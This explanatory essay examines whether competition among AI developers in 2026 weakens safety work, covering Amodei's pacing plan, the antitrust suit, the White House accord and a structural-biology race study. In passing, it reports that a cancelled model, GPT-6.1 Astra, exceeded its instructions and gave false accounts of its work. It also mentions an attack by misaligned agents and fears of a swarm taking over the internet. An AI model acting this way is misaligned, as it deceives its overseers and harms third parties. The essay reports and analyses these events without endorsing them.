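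Abandoning a finished model was expensive because OpenAI had already paid to train it, but it was less expensive than it looks. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, OpenAI had added two other models to its range the week before, and more were on the way. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor.

Customers would also notice these faults. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work. Competition can encourage a company to fix such faults, so this case doesn't show much about dangers that customers can't see. The August slowdown is better evidence about those dangers, because Astra's cyber skills threatened third parties and probably attracted some buyers.

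### A slowdown by agreement

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of several AI developers, including chief scientists and co-founders, signed a statement in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

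On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made the same argument publicly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, but that today's models are capable enough to learn from, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

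The plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

A developer can take only the first step alone. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which is the central point of the race models.

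Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day. Altman adopted the first step for OpenAI. Musk was more guarded, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding capabilities back would make public rankings less informative without slowing research.

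Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models' behaviour, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. The argument holds for faults like those in GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is much less convincing for an attack on a company that never bought the model.

#### The cartel objection

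Competition law normally prohibits rivals from agreeing to produce less, whatever their motive. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court. They argued that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They did not object to each company slowing down on its own, Huamani reports.

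David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and described the request for an antitrust exemption as a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. Others worried that any exemption would favour established companies over newcomers.

Lawyers disagree about how strong the legal case is. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and that existing doctrine protects them. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had hurt themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety procedures and let slower releases follow. Holland & Knight's lawyers found that existing legal exemptions give only partial protection.

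Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the antitrust division, pointed out that rivals can also agree to limit quality. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could likewise adopt a common safety standard and agree not to exceed it.

The objection has some merit because a slowdown hurts the leader least. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry increases the danger but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf wants governments to set the pace because companies shouldn't police themselves. Amodei had also asked for government help, so they disagree mainly about who can be trusted to design the remedy.

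#### The White House accord

The US government chose a weaker arrangement. Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

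The companies promised four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method.

The companies have until 31 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Neither deadline had passed by early December, so it is too early to know whether the signatories kept their promises.

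The accord could still increase safety spending, because every signatory has to pay for teams and auditors. Since they all pay, none gains an advantage over the others. But the accord sets no minimum budget and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

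#### The releases that followed

Amodei had not asked developers to stop releasing models, and none of them stopped. Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Meta released Muse Wonder in October. Google followed with Gemini 4 Carbon, and in November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Within ten weeks of his essay, four of the leading American developers had released stronger models, and the top place on the Artificial Analysis index had changed hands twice.

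Releases are an imperfect measure of pace, because companies had trained some of these models, or started to, before September. No one can know how much faster the releases would have come without the essay. But a developer watching its rivals that autumn would have seen little sign that they were slowing down.

In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but arguing that a leading company can counteract it. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. According to Amodei, once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This tactic would work through competition for staff, which the race models leave out. Amodei offers only personal experience as evidence, and the tactic seems likely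 to work best for practices that are cheap to copy.

This time the essay proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

### Is competition the cause?

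The companies often blame competition. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all refer to other developers in their weakened promises, and more than a thousand employees signed a statement about competitive pressure. This testimony is useful because these people know how their companies make decisions. But a company that wants to release a model for the money would rather blame its rivals. There are three other possible explanations.

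Losing safety researchers could weaken safety work even without competition. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, quit in February 2026, writing of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and that his post about leaving reached 159 million views. David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's safety report, left OpenAI soon afterwards. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers that same week.

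These people mostly say they left because their companies were already too careless, so the departures seem to be more a result of weak safety practice than a cause, though they may then make it worse. Robinson wanted people to look beyond specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture, and Mowshowitz adds that people determined to get round rules will find a way. OpenAI and Anthropic face much the same rivals, but Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's culture considerably better, so if culture matters that much, competition can't be the whole explanation.

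**Revenue and investors.** A company with no rivals would still want to earn money sooner. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had filed confidentially for stock market listings by the summer of 2026. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI earlier that year, warned that the company was tuning its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare, which a monopoly might well do too.

Rivalry should matter more for delays, because a monopoly that waits a month loses a month's sales, while a company with close rivals may also lose customers. This makes revenue pressure and competition hard to separate in practice. Investors can also reward caution, and Bergmayer suggested that doubts about the markets before a listing might make companies more careful.

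When Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode challenged Amodei, he listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos, strictly filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these were expensive. Calvin's counterexamples included compute deals worth $500 billion, the weakened promise to pause and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will see capability spending as a form of safety spending, which makes it even harder to tell how much it spends on each.

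Governments have pushed developers toward both more and less caution. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and officials approved customers one by one during the preview. Neither that delay nor the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 shows how cautious the companies would have been by choice.

Military customers have mostly pushed the other way. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #166* that Google signed a contract with the US Department of War in the spring that allows any lawful use and commits Google to change or remove safety barriers on request. He says Google faced no deadline or pressure to agree. Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon restricted its use of them. The Pentagon confirmed its ban on Mythos on 3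 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A government customer that punishes one company for its limits can therefore give that company's rivals a competitive reason to drop theirs.

Competition probably explains much of the change in pause commitments, because the new clauses are about competitors. It explains less well why developers spend so little on safety. Nobody has figures for safety spending from before and after a change in competition, and OpenAI was denying chips to its safety team while it was clearly ahead.

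### A better-measured race

Scientists also race each other, and structural biology offers much better data. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the prestige. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the field to test whether competition makes people do worse work.

They used the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers deposit the structures they have solved. It records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the result, which shows roughly how long the team worked on the structure. It also gives standard measures of quality, such as how much detail the data can resolve and how well the proposed structure fits the data.

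Hill and Stein went beyond comparing crowded projects with quiet ones, because many things affect which projects attract rivals. They used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would receive. Proteins with more potential drew more competing teams, which finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

The race to be first probably caused most of the link between a protein's importance and the low quality of its structure. Important proteins might also be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which were funded to solve large numbers of structures and had less reason to care about being first. The link was much weaker for these groups, although difficulty should have affected their work just as much.

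In a working-paper version, Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the rushed structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Even the lower figure is large for a field in which other teams can redo a poor result.

Their companion study, *Scooped!*, measured the penalty for coming second. Teams that lost a race received about 20% fewer citations than the winners, or around 45% of the pair's total. Researchers they surveyed expected to lose more. Scientists were rushing partly because they overestimated the penalty, and AI developers may do the same if they believe that the first to automate research will win permanently.

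The comparison with biology has limits. When a biologist rushes and produces a blurry structure, the whole field can see its quality scores, but a rushed AI model may have faults that nobody can measure, which makes it easier for developers to cut corners. Doing so is more dangerous in AI because the harm may fall on people outside the industry. There are also fewer AI developers than laboratories, and they watch each other more closely, which could help them agree to slow down.

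Analysts can't yet repeat Hill and Stein's test on AI. They would need a measure of safety as objective as the archive's quality scores, and a group of developers that builds frontier models without trying to be first. Regular figures for testing time and safety compute would at least let them see whether both fall when a rival catches up. Anthropic has said it will keep publishing its compute figures, so analysts may have a series for one company within a year or two.
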